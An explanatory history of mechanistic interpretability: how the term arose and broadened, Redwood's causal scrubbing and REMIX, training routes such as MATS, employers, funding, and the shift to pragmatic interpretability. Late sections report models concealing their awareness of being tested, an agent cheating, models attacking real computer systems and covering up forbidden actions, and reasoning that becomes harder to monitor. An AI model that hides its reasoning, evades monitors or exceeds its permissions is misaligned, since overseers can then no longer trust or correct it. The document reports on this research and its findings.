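# How mechanistic interpretability became a career and an academic field

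## What does "mechanistic interpretability" mean, and where did the phrase begin?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies the inside of neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. A training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good, but engineers cannot simply read off how the network gets its answers. Mechanistic interpretability originally meant reverse-engineering the network's computation into parts that a person can understand. Chris Olah, a Canadian researcher, coined the phrase, and it came into public use through a series of articles that he and his colleagues at OpenAI began in 2020. Many people now use it for almost any study of a model's internals. Who counts as a mechanistic interpretability researcher and when the field began both depend on which meaning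 is used.

### The basic terms

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input, such as a photograph or a sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network to a computer running a program. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs, and the network's architecture to the processor.

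A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a topic. If a layer of the network has 500 neurons, its activations form a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. This definition is not fully settled. Olah admitted that defining a feature as a meaningful property people can put into words leaves out any feature they do not understand, and he preferred to describe features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be split.

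A circuit is a small group of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out one identifiable task. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond when earlier features detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Saliency maps and probes are among the tools for studying models that come up repeatedly in the history of the phrase. A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input most affected the model's output. For a photograph that the model labels "dog", it might highlight the pixels around the snout, without showing what the model did with them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations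 contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to deal with this problem. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the original network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will have a single meaning.

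### From saliency maps to circuits

Around 2018, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, at least to people who worked on images, which were what most machine learning researchers had in mind. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the phrase by two academics who study language models, describes saliency maps as dominant but already losing trust. Critical papers included *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*.

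Olah was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, where many of his colleagues shared these doubts. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah recounted this in social media posts in 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. He wanted a name that would help such sceptics see that he was doing something different, so that they would give it a second look. When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the name for its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

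That recollection dates from about six years later, but it fits what the team published at the time. The Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped found. Distill described InceptionV1 as having around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to try to understand each one and its connections. The articles were short, anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel, and the editors invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields.

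*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" to the thread, but the phrase does not appear in this essay. The closest wording is in its contributions note, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018.

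The essay's main example shows what the new name was meant to cover. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues first generated images that made one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated it most and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated pictures, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started.

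These tests all probe the neuron from outside. The team then examined the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights between them follow the shape of the curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. So the neuron responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. As a last check, the team set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, without copying the trained ones, and the result behaved much like the original.

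Somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. A saliency map allows no such test. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that studying circuits narrows the scope of their claims, since a statement about one circuit covers far less than a statement about what the whole model does.

Several of the people involved then moved to Anthropic, an AI company that Olah co-founded in 2021, and began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread. This series moved from image models to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations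 performed by transformers". The paper compared this work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program, which is a file of machine instructions.

Olah also used the comparison to argue for studying a network's weights. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check its behaviour on each, and Olah pointed out that a saliency map deals with this by staying close to one input at a time. A programmer can instead read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also such a description, if anyone can learn to read them. He warned that this should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

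The first results fell far short of that. Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers, and left out one of the two main types of component because they had made little progress in understanding it. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96 layers with both types.

The definition spread anyway. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, wrote a widely used guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), which describes the field as starting from the learned weights and working towards algorithms that people can interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, set a more demanding goal of completely specifying the network's computation, possibly as explicitly as in pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms.

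### Four senses of the phrase

By then many people were using the phrase for work that met neither standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four senses in 2024. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, meaning the internal steps that turn an input into an output, with evidence that those steps produce the result. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations.

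The two cultural senses depend on who does the research. In the narrow one, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. That community formed around Olah's work and the AI safety movement. It was separate from an older academic community that had studied the internals of language models since about 2016 and publishes mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field and whom they work with. The broad cultural sense includes all interpretability research from both communities, especially research on language models.

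Three examples show how far the senses come apart.

| | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, on most readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe with no causal test | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Interpretability paper by ACL researchers | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | No | Yes |

Induction heads are the standard example of success in mechanistic interpretability. A language model given the sequence "ABABA" tends to continue with "B". Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and two of them working in turn can explain this continuation. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the symbol just before it. At the final "A", a head in a later layer locates a "B" marked "preceded by A" and raises the probability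 that "B" comes next. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits this explanation.

The explanation identifies internal parts of the model and what each contributes, and it came from Anthropic, so it meets the criteria in every column. But some causality researchers would reserve the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. To meet that standard, the explanation would also have to show how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair and how attending to the earlier "B" leads to a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this stricter definition would exclude most of the field's early work and that few people have adopted it.

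Whether a linear probe counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. If a researcher trains a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and it reliably tells true sentences from false ones, the researcher has learned something about the model's internals. That is enough for the broad technical sense. To satisfy the narrow one, the researcher would also have to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change. The extra test matters because, in some early studies without proper controls, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In the narrow cultural sense, the probe would count only if its author had come in through the AI safety community rather than through ACL.

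A paper by ACL researchers can meet the strictest technical definition of mechanistic interpretability in common use but not the cultural one. Activation patching, for example, provides direct causal evidence by replacing some of a model's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first uses on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of which appeared at BlackboxNLP, the ACL community's interpretability workshop. In a 2022 guide, Nanda counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability and traced it to a later paper on editing facts in language models, but placed that paper outside the field. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. It is hard to find a technical rule that would include the method but exclude the paper that used it.

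### What the phrase came to mean by 2026

The phrase's meaning was probably bound to broaden, since reverse-engineering a network requires first examining its parts, and work that only examines them is easily given the same name. But the phrase has also lost the contrast it was coined to express. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that methods related to saliency maps had returned as ordinary tools of mechanistic interpretability. Olah wrote in 2024 that his phrase had become an umbrella term.

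Google DeepMind's interpretability team defined the broad sense of the term in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Under this definition, work is "mechanistic" if it is about model internals and "interpretability" if it helps to understand or explain behaviour. Reverse-engineering is no longer required.

In mid-2026 a post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, to help newcomers read the older literature. According to *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" now covers any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand, explain or predict what a model does. The original aim of fully reverse-engineering a model is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. If an older text says that mechanistic interpretability would expose a model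 that behaves well in training only to hide other goals, a reader in 2026 might picture a probe, when the author may well have been counting on full reverse-engineering.

The post's author thought the change reasonable. One commenter, who admitted to not working in the field, disagreed and asked whether people really applied the phrase to things like linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms. "If so, that seems perverse," the commenter wrote. They wanted to keep "mechanistic interpretability" for studying how a trained network computes something useful, as with the curve detectors, and to use plain "interpretability" for the rest. Someone replied that people do use the phrase that broadly, and linked to the posters from that year's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

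The commenter is right about the history. A probe with no causal test shows what information the activations hold but does not explain the computation, so it falls outside any fair reading of the 2021 definition. The reply is right about usage, and newcomers will need the broad sense of the term to follow a workshop programme or a job advertisement.

Neither company now prioritises the ambitious aim. DeepMind's definition came with a turn towards more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The aim still has defenders, including Nick Cammarata, the second author of the 2020 essay, who by October 2026 had joined Goodfire and gone back to reading neurons and circuits directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly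 tangled, and so turned to sparse autoencoders, which meant studying a second model instead of the first. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He found that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret.

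## How did newcomers learn to do it?

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, wanted dozens of newcomers to study language models in parallel. Researchers had no shared standard for judging an explanation of a model's behaviour, and Redwood expected their work to be unreliable without one. So it developed a test called causal scrubbing and taught it that winter in a programme named REMIX. Before the programme ended, its organisers had begun to doubt the research itself. Training continued elsewhere, notably in MATS, where newcomers work under an established researcher.

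Redwood had taken up interpretability only in late 2021, as Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt recounted in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026). Anthropic had shown them unpublished work that later became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Shlegeris thought the subject suited his strength in mathematics.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a model's behaviour specifies which parts matter and what information each one carries, which implies that much else does not matter. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation by changing as much of the rest as possible at once and measuring how well the model still works.

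Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces the method with a toy model that takes three numbers and answers true or false. The researcher first draws the explanation as a graph and matches each step to a part of the model. In this explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D answers "true" if either check succeeds, while the third number and part C play no role.

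The next step is to replace activations, for example when the input is (5, 6, 7). If the explanation is right, A's activation matters only because it encodes whether the first number is above 3. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is also above 3, so the test substitutes A's activation on that input, which should work just as well. C's activation can come from any input, so the test picks one at random. The test works backwards from the output and makes every kind of replacement the explanation allows. Many researchers had instead set a part's activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objected that this changes the model, when the claim is only that the part carries no relevant information about the particular input.

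Finally, the researcher measures how much of the model's performance remains after scrubbing, usually by its loss, a penalty for bad predictions. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 0.2, and shuffling its outputs at random among the inputs raises the loss to 1.2. After scrubbing, the loss is 0.4. Shuffling raised the loss by 1.0 and scrubbing raised it by only 0.2, so the explanation recovers 80 per cent of the performance.

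Redwood tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains as many opening as closing ones. The third reads from right to left and checks that every opening parenthesis has a partner. This part of the explanation recovered 93 per cent. When the team added claims about how the heads get their information, the figure fell to 88 per cent for the first two heads, 84 per cent for the third and 72 per cent for all the claims together. More detailed claims allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

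The results were worse for induction heads, which continue "ABABA" with "B". The standard explanation of these heads was the field's best-known success. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of it on a two-layer language model, using text where induction was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads mattered, but the standard explanation accounted for only 35 per cent of that difference.

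The team also tested each part of the explanation separately. An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match. The explanation recovered 90 per cent for the values and 79 per cent for the keys, but only 51 per cent for the queries. The induction heads turned out to use information from several other heads and from more than one preceding word. One revised explanation reached 91 per cent, but only by exempting some of the early heads from the test. Redwood's final version was more specific and recovered 86 per cent.

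A low score is evidence against an explanation, but a high score does not prove it. A vague explanation can score well because it permits few replacements, which leaves few chances for the score to fall. For example, the claim that the parenthesis model's output depends on whether the string is balanced scores 100 per cent but does not explain how the model works. An explanation can also score well if it names the wrong property, as long as that property usually occurs with the right one. Redwood first supposed that two of the heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and this explanation scored 88 per cent. The heads also checked the first symbol, which the team could not have learned from the score alone.

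Even the percentages are hard to interpret. The parenthesis model's 72 per cent corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have had a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse than this but still scored 72 per cent, because zero on the scale was the loss after shuffling, 4.30. That loss was high because the model is very confident, even when shuffling makes its answers wrong.

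A few months after publication, one of the method's authors said it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what the numbers meant. The author found it plausible that the explanations were good enough for making AI safe, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Neel Nanda, who was then writing his glossary for newcomers, liked the method but worried that its standard for calling something a circuit was too strict.

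### REMIX

Redwood Research announced REMIX in autumn 2022, planning to bring 30 to 50 participants to Berkeley for at least a month, mostly in December or January. Redwood would pay them for their time and cover their housing and travel. Applicants needed basic Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in any science, including biology and economics.

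The first week was a course. Participants would learn Redwood's software on Monday, reproduce known results about induction heads on Tuesday, test them with causal scrubbing on Wednesday and turn to the parenthesis model on Thursday. On Friday they would study a circuit that Redwood researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an older language model from OpenAI. When a sentence mentions Bob and Alice and stops just before saying who Alice gives something to, the model fills in Bob. The researchers had worked out which attention heads were involved, but nobody knew why other heads changed their behaviour to compensate when the main ones were removed.

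After that, small groups would try to explain other behaviours, probably in the same model. They could explore with any technique, but they had to apply causal scrubbing to all serious results before submitting them for internal review. Redwood hoped to explain many more behaviours, find people to hire and practise running a large research collaboration.

Shlegeris acknowledged the plan's weaknesses in the announcement. He called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, since Redwood had picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. An early attempt to explain a more ordinary behaviour, how a model chooses between "is" and "was", had found a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do also involves many small effects. He still expected the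 research to be worthwhile, but said that training people and gaining experience with large projects were also reasons to run REMIX.

The number of people who came is uncertain. A 2023 critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a range of 30 to 50, but that was the planned number. The critique also said, based on conversations, that many of the projects lacked adequate mentoring and failed in ways Redwood could have avoided. This evidence is second-hand, but it points to a problem that causal scrubbing could not solve. The test makes a finished explanation easier to check, but beginners also need help choosing a question and knowing when to drop it.

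MLAB, a three-week machine learning bootcamp that Redwood ran for about 40 people in December 2021, provides a little more evidence about careers. In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris said that many participants, perhaps a majority, now work on AI safety, but that many would probably have done so anyway. Greenblatt came to Redwood to write and teach material for the bootcamp, then moved to Redwood's interpretability research.

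### Why Redwood stopped

The 2023 critique also reported that Redwood was moving away from mechanistic interpretability and did not plan to pursue it for more than another six months. The critics asked whether it had made sense to train so many people in a field the organisation was about to leave. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that the organisation's biggest mistake had been growing too quickly. He also called causal scrubbing its most significant output so far.

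According to Redwood's later account, the doubts were serious even before REMIX began. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that explanations they had believed got unimpressive scores when they tested them with causal scrubbing. Greenblatt had also spent a long time studying how small models chose between "is" and "was". He could list many of the rules of thumb the models used, but found no simple way to write them down together. During a week-long break in REMIX in December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether the research was worth so much of Redwood's effort.

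They then looked for safety problems that only a detailed, human-readable explanation could solve, but there often seemed to be an easier way to solve the ones they considered. When they later tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple methods did better than their sophisticated ones. Looking back, Shlegeris said "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically".

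This is a strong verdict from people who had put more than a year into the work, but some of it concerns Redwood rather than the field. Greenblatt blamed many of their mistakes on inexperience in directing research, and noted that his own results came from small models and might not carry over fully to large ones. The low scores also seem to have mattered more in retrospect than at first. The write-up on induction heads called the results not very surprising, and some of the researchers behind the original explanation had come close to guessing the 35 per cent score.

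In a later review of the causal scrubbing post, Shlegeris valued the method mainly for its negative results, which had convinced Redwood to stop. He thought these results had little influence on anyone else. Another commenter disagreed and pointed to follow-up work.

### MATS

Greenblatt thought it reasonable for Nanda to pick promising interpretability projects for trainees at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) to work on. Each mentor or team there leads a group of trainees, called a stream, and sets its entry requirements. A mentor may ask applicants to answer hard questions or complete a research task, and can turn everyone down.

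Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported in their review of the summer 2023 round that 461 people applied and 69 entered a month of remote training. Sixty then did about eight weeks of research under 15 mentors, mostly in Berkeley. One mentor accepted nobody, and the least selective accepted 31 per cent of applicants. The trainees wrote a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. Some then continued for several months in London or Berkeley.

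What trainees learned depended heavily on their stream. About a quarter had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter worked on a project their mentor had assigned or put on a list. The rest were in between. About half said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project. Mentors often had just an hour or two a week for each trainee, so MATS hired coaches to help with planning, productivity and careers. A quarter of the trainees never attended a session of the general course on AI safety, probably because many mentors had set their own reading.

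About a fifth of the final projects that summer were on mechanistic interpretability. In the winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 trainees, 37 per cent of the final talks were on mechanistic interpretability and 52 per cent were on interpretability of any kind. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because one figure counts projects and the other counts talks, but interpretability was clearly a large part of the programme.

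The MATS organisers decided that the programme focused too much on interpretability and planned to choose a smaller share of mentors from that area. They estimated that about 500 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research. A round of about 60 trainees equalled 12 per cent of that number, and MATS was running two rounds a year. By favouring one kind of mentor, it could unintentionally change what the whole field worked on.

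Nanda's stream had an extra selection stage. In winter 2023–24, his applicants first took a month-long remote course that ended in a short period of research, and the results helped decide who entered the main programme. By then Nanda was at Google DeepMind, where he leads an interpretability team.

Applicants for the 2025–26 round began by spending about 12 hours on a small research problem and writing up what they found. This showed more directly than an exam or interview would whether they could choose a question, run experiments and judge the results. Around 32 people then entered an exploration stage, where they tried out research with Nanda's guidance. About eight continued to the full research stage, and the rest left with a few weeks' training.

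The research taste newcomers were learning had also changed. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

### Guides, tools and fellowships

Many newcomers started without a mentor. Nanda's glossary explained the vocabulary, and he followed it with a list of 200 open problems, many small enough for a beginner to attempt alone. He also wrote TransformerLens, a free software library that lets users load a language model, record its activations and replace them partway through a computation. With it, experiments such as activation patching take a few lines of code. Redwood had built its own powerful software for REMIX, but it was so awkward for outsiders to use that Redwood's researchers advised most people to write their own code for causal scrubbing.

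ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, turned this material into a course. The course, which grew partly out of the MLAB curriculum, runs for several weeks at a time in London. Participants build a transformer, then use TransformerLens to find induction heads and reproduce published circuits. The exercises are free online, so many people work through them alone before applying to MATS.

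Some newcomers later join the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company announced in late 2024. Fellows spend several months on a research project, with a stipend, money for computing and a mentor from Anthropic. In 2025, fellows led work on free tools for tracing circuits in language models, which let outsiders use methods that Anthropic had developed internally.

Arthur Conmy's career shows how these routes connect. In 2022 Conmy worked with Kevin Wang and Alexandre Variengien at Redwood Research on the "Bob and Alice" circuit, and Redwood credited their work as a strong inspiration for causal scrubbing. Conmy then led the development of ACDC, a method inspired by causal scrubbing that automatically searches a model for the connections that matter to a given behaviour. ACDC helps researchers come up with an explanation, whereas causal scrubbing mostly tests one they already have. Conmy's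 co-authors on ACDC included Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had helped write the causal scrubbing post and became a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24. Conmy later joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

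## Who employs interpretability researchers, and what are they asked to do?

Outside universities, most interpretability researchers work for AI companies or for small organisations funded by donations, governments or investors. Around 2021, their main task was to find out how neural networks compute. By late 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had redirected their teams towards current safety problems, such as detecting when a model misbehaves. Goodfire, a start-up, was also using investors' money to pursue the older aim, and OpenAI had considered buying the company.

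### The large AI companies

Anthropic has had an interpretability team since its founding in 2021, when Olah and several colleagues arrived from OpenAI. The team became known for sparse autoencoders, which it trained on a one-layer model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

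A typical recent product is a tool that turns activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. A close reconstruction means that the description carried much of the activation's information. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this.

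Tom McGrath started Google DeepMind's interpretability team and later co-founded Goodfire. Neel Nanda joined DeepMind in 2023 and soon took over the team. In 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders did not have to train their own. The team is small for its influence. Eight people signed the 2025 post announcing its change of direction.

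At OpenAI, interpretability continued after Olah's group left. Cammarata stayed for some years and started a project, published in 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the roughly 300,000 neurons of the older GPT-2 XL. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved shortly before the paper appeared. In late 2025 Gao's group trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

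OpenAI has since lost more people to Anthropic. Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing both worked on the 2023 neuron project. Wu was at Anthropic by January 2025, and Mossing by May 2026.

### Apollo, EleutherAI and Goodfire

Apollo Research opened in London in 2023 to test models for deception and study their internals. Lee Sharkey led the interpretability work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, lists six authors at Apollo. The group's most distinctive project was a method for splitting a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts.

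Apollo's interpretability group broke up during 2025. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun took the work on weights to Goodfire, while Bilal Chughtai went to Google DeepMind. Apollo kept its other speciality, evaluating models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Apollo agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it if a model did.

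EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build open versions of large language models. It became a non-profit institute in 2023, with Stella Biderman as executive director and Nora Belrose as head of interpretability. Its main contribution to the field was releasing models that anyone could inspect. Each Pythia model, released in 2023, came with 154 copies saved at different points in training, so researchers could watch a circuit form. Volunteers and trainees used Pythia to build some of the first sparse autoencoders for language models. In 2024 EleutherAI released its own autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3, along with the code to train more.

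Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024 to make interpretability a business. It recruited founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some professors on leave. Goodfire sells a platform for examining and changing models, with versions for language models, biology and robotics. When a model misbehaves, customers usually want to know why, and Goodfire has also worked on finding the causes. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data as well as its models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples.

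### How many researchers, and who pays them?

Stephen McAleese, who has twice tried to count the people working in AI safety, estimated in 2025 that about 600 worked full-time on technical AI safety. Interpretability was among the three largest categories. His figures for the ten organisations he listed under interpretability add up to 122 people, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic (40) and Goodfire (29) account for more than half.

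The figure of 122 is a rough estimate that overcounts some groups and undercounts others. McAleese gave each organisation a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while nobody at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Apollo or EleutherAI does. He also left out people who work on safety at organisations not labelled as safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, pointed out that this excludes much of academia, that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the researcher's own centre was listed with 10 people when it had nearer 18. McAleese agreed that his count missed work not labelled as safety. It would also miss most of the ACL researchers who study language models, for the same reason.

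Counting researchers by subject instead gives a similar number. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on that topic alone, and lists university researchers such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov as well as Olah and Gao. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. A few hundred is therefore a fair guess for 2025, though the count depends mostly on whether it includes academics and people who work on probes.

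The large companies pay for their own teams, and philanthropy supports much of the rest. The largest philanthropic funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which in early 2025 offered about $40 million for technical safety research, including interpretability. Governments became involved later. The UK's AI Security Institute employs researchers who study model internals, led by Joseph Bloom, who previously built free interpretability tools at a small non-profit.

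Goodfire depends on investors. Less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, and *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the participants. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), the next round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, and Salesforce and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. The round was almost four times what Open Philanthropy had offered for all of technical safety.

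### Why Google DeepMind turned to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team announced on 1 December 2025 that over the past year it had shifted its main goal from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability. This means using whatever knowledge of a model's internals helps with a current safety problem and judging the work by measurable results.

One reason was disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on for much of 2024. In a test published in March 2025, the team used probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, but probes on the autoencoders' features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Any method that finds a model's real concepts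 should have done well on this test, since a chatbot needs the concept of harmful intent.

The autoencoders also lose a good deal of what the model computes. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao's team had reported roughly a tenth for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Bushnaq thought papers had made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, because a good model needs a great deal of extra training to improve its loss slightly. Nanda replied that this seemed true, although converting the loss into computing power accurately is hard, and that he still expected the autoencoders to be useful.

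The other reason was that the models had changed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents in complicated environments and reasoning at length. A circuit that explains the next word of one sentence does little to explain why an agent cheated after several hours of work. By then Nanda had told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

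The team therefore changed how it chooses projects. Researchers now pick a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a safety goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues advise trying the simplest methods on it first and turning to new techniques only when these fail. The simple methods include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, probing, and steering, which means adding chosen numbers to the activations to push behaviour in one direction. The team still allows curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the discovery is real.

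In a talk given the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet sometimes recognised that it was in a safety test, so good behaviour in the test proved little. Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress that recognition and see how the model behaved. Simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton would have done worse science if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Gao, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, also defended the ambitious aim that month. The objection is a good reason for somebody to continue long-term research, but it is less help to a team deciding which long-term research to do. The DeepMind researchers had already spent a year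 or more on one promising approach. They did not drop it entirely, and released a second set of autoencoders, for the Gemma 3 models, later in December.

### Anthropic follows

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted most of its effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic made the change because it now needed the team for other work. Disappointment played a smaller part than it had at DeepMind, although Lindsey acknowledged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

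The first need is monitoring. Developers had relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, developers need people who can read those activations.

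Anthropic also wants researchers to help investigate why its models misbehave. Its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company had to explain why publicly. Lindsey noted that the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation led to the decision. A third task is to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

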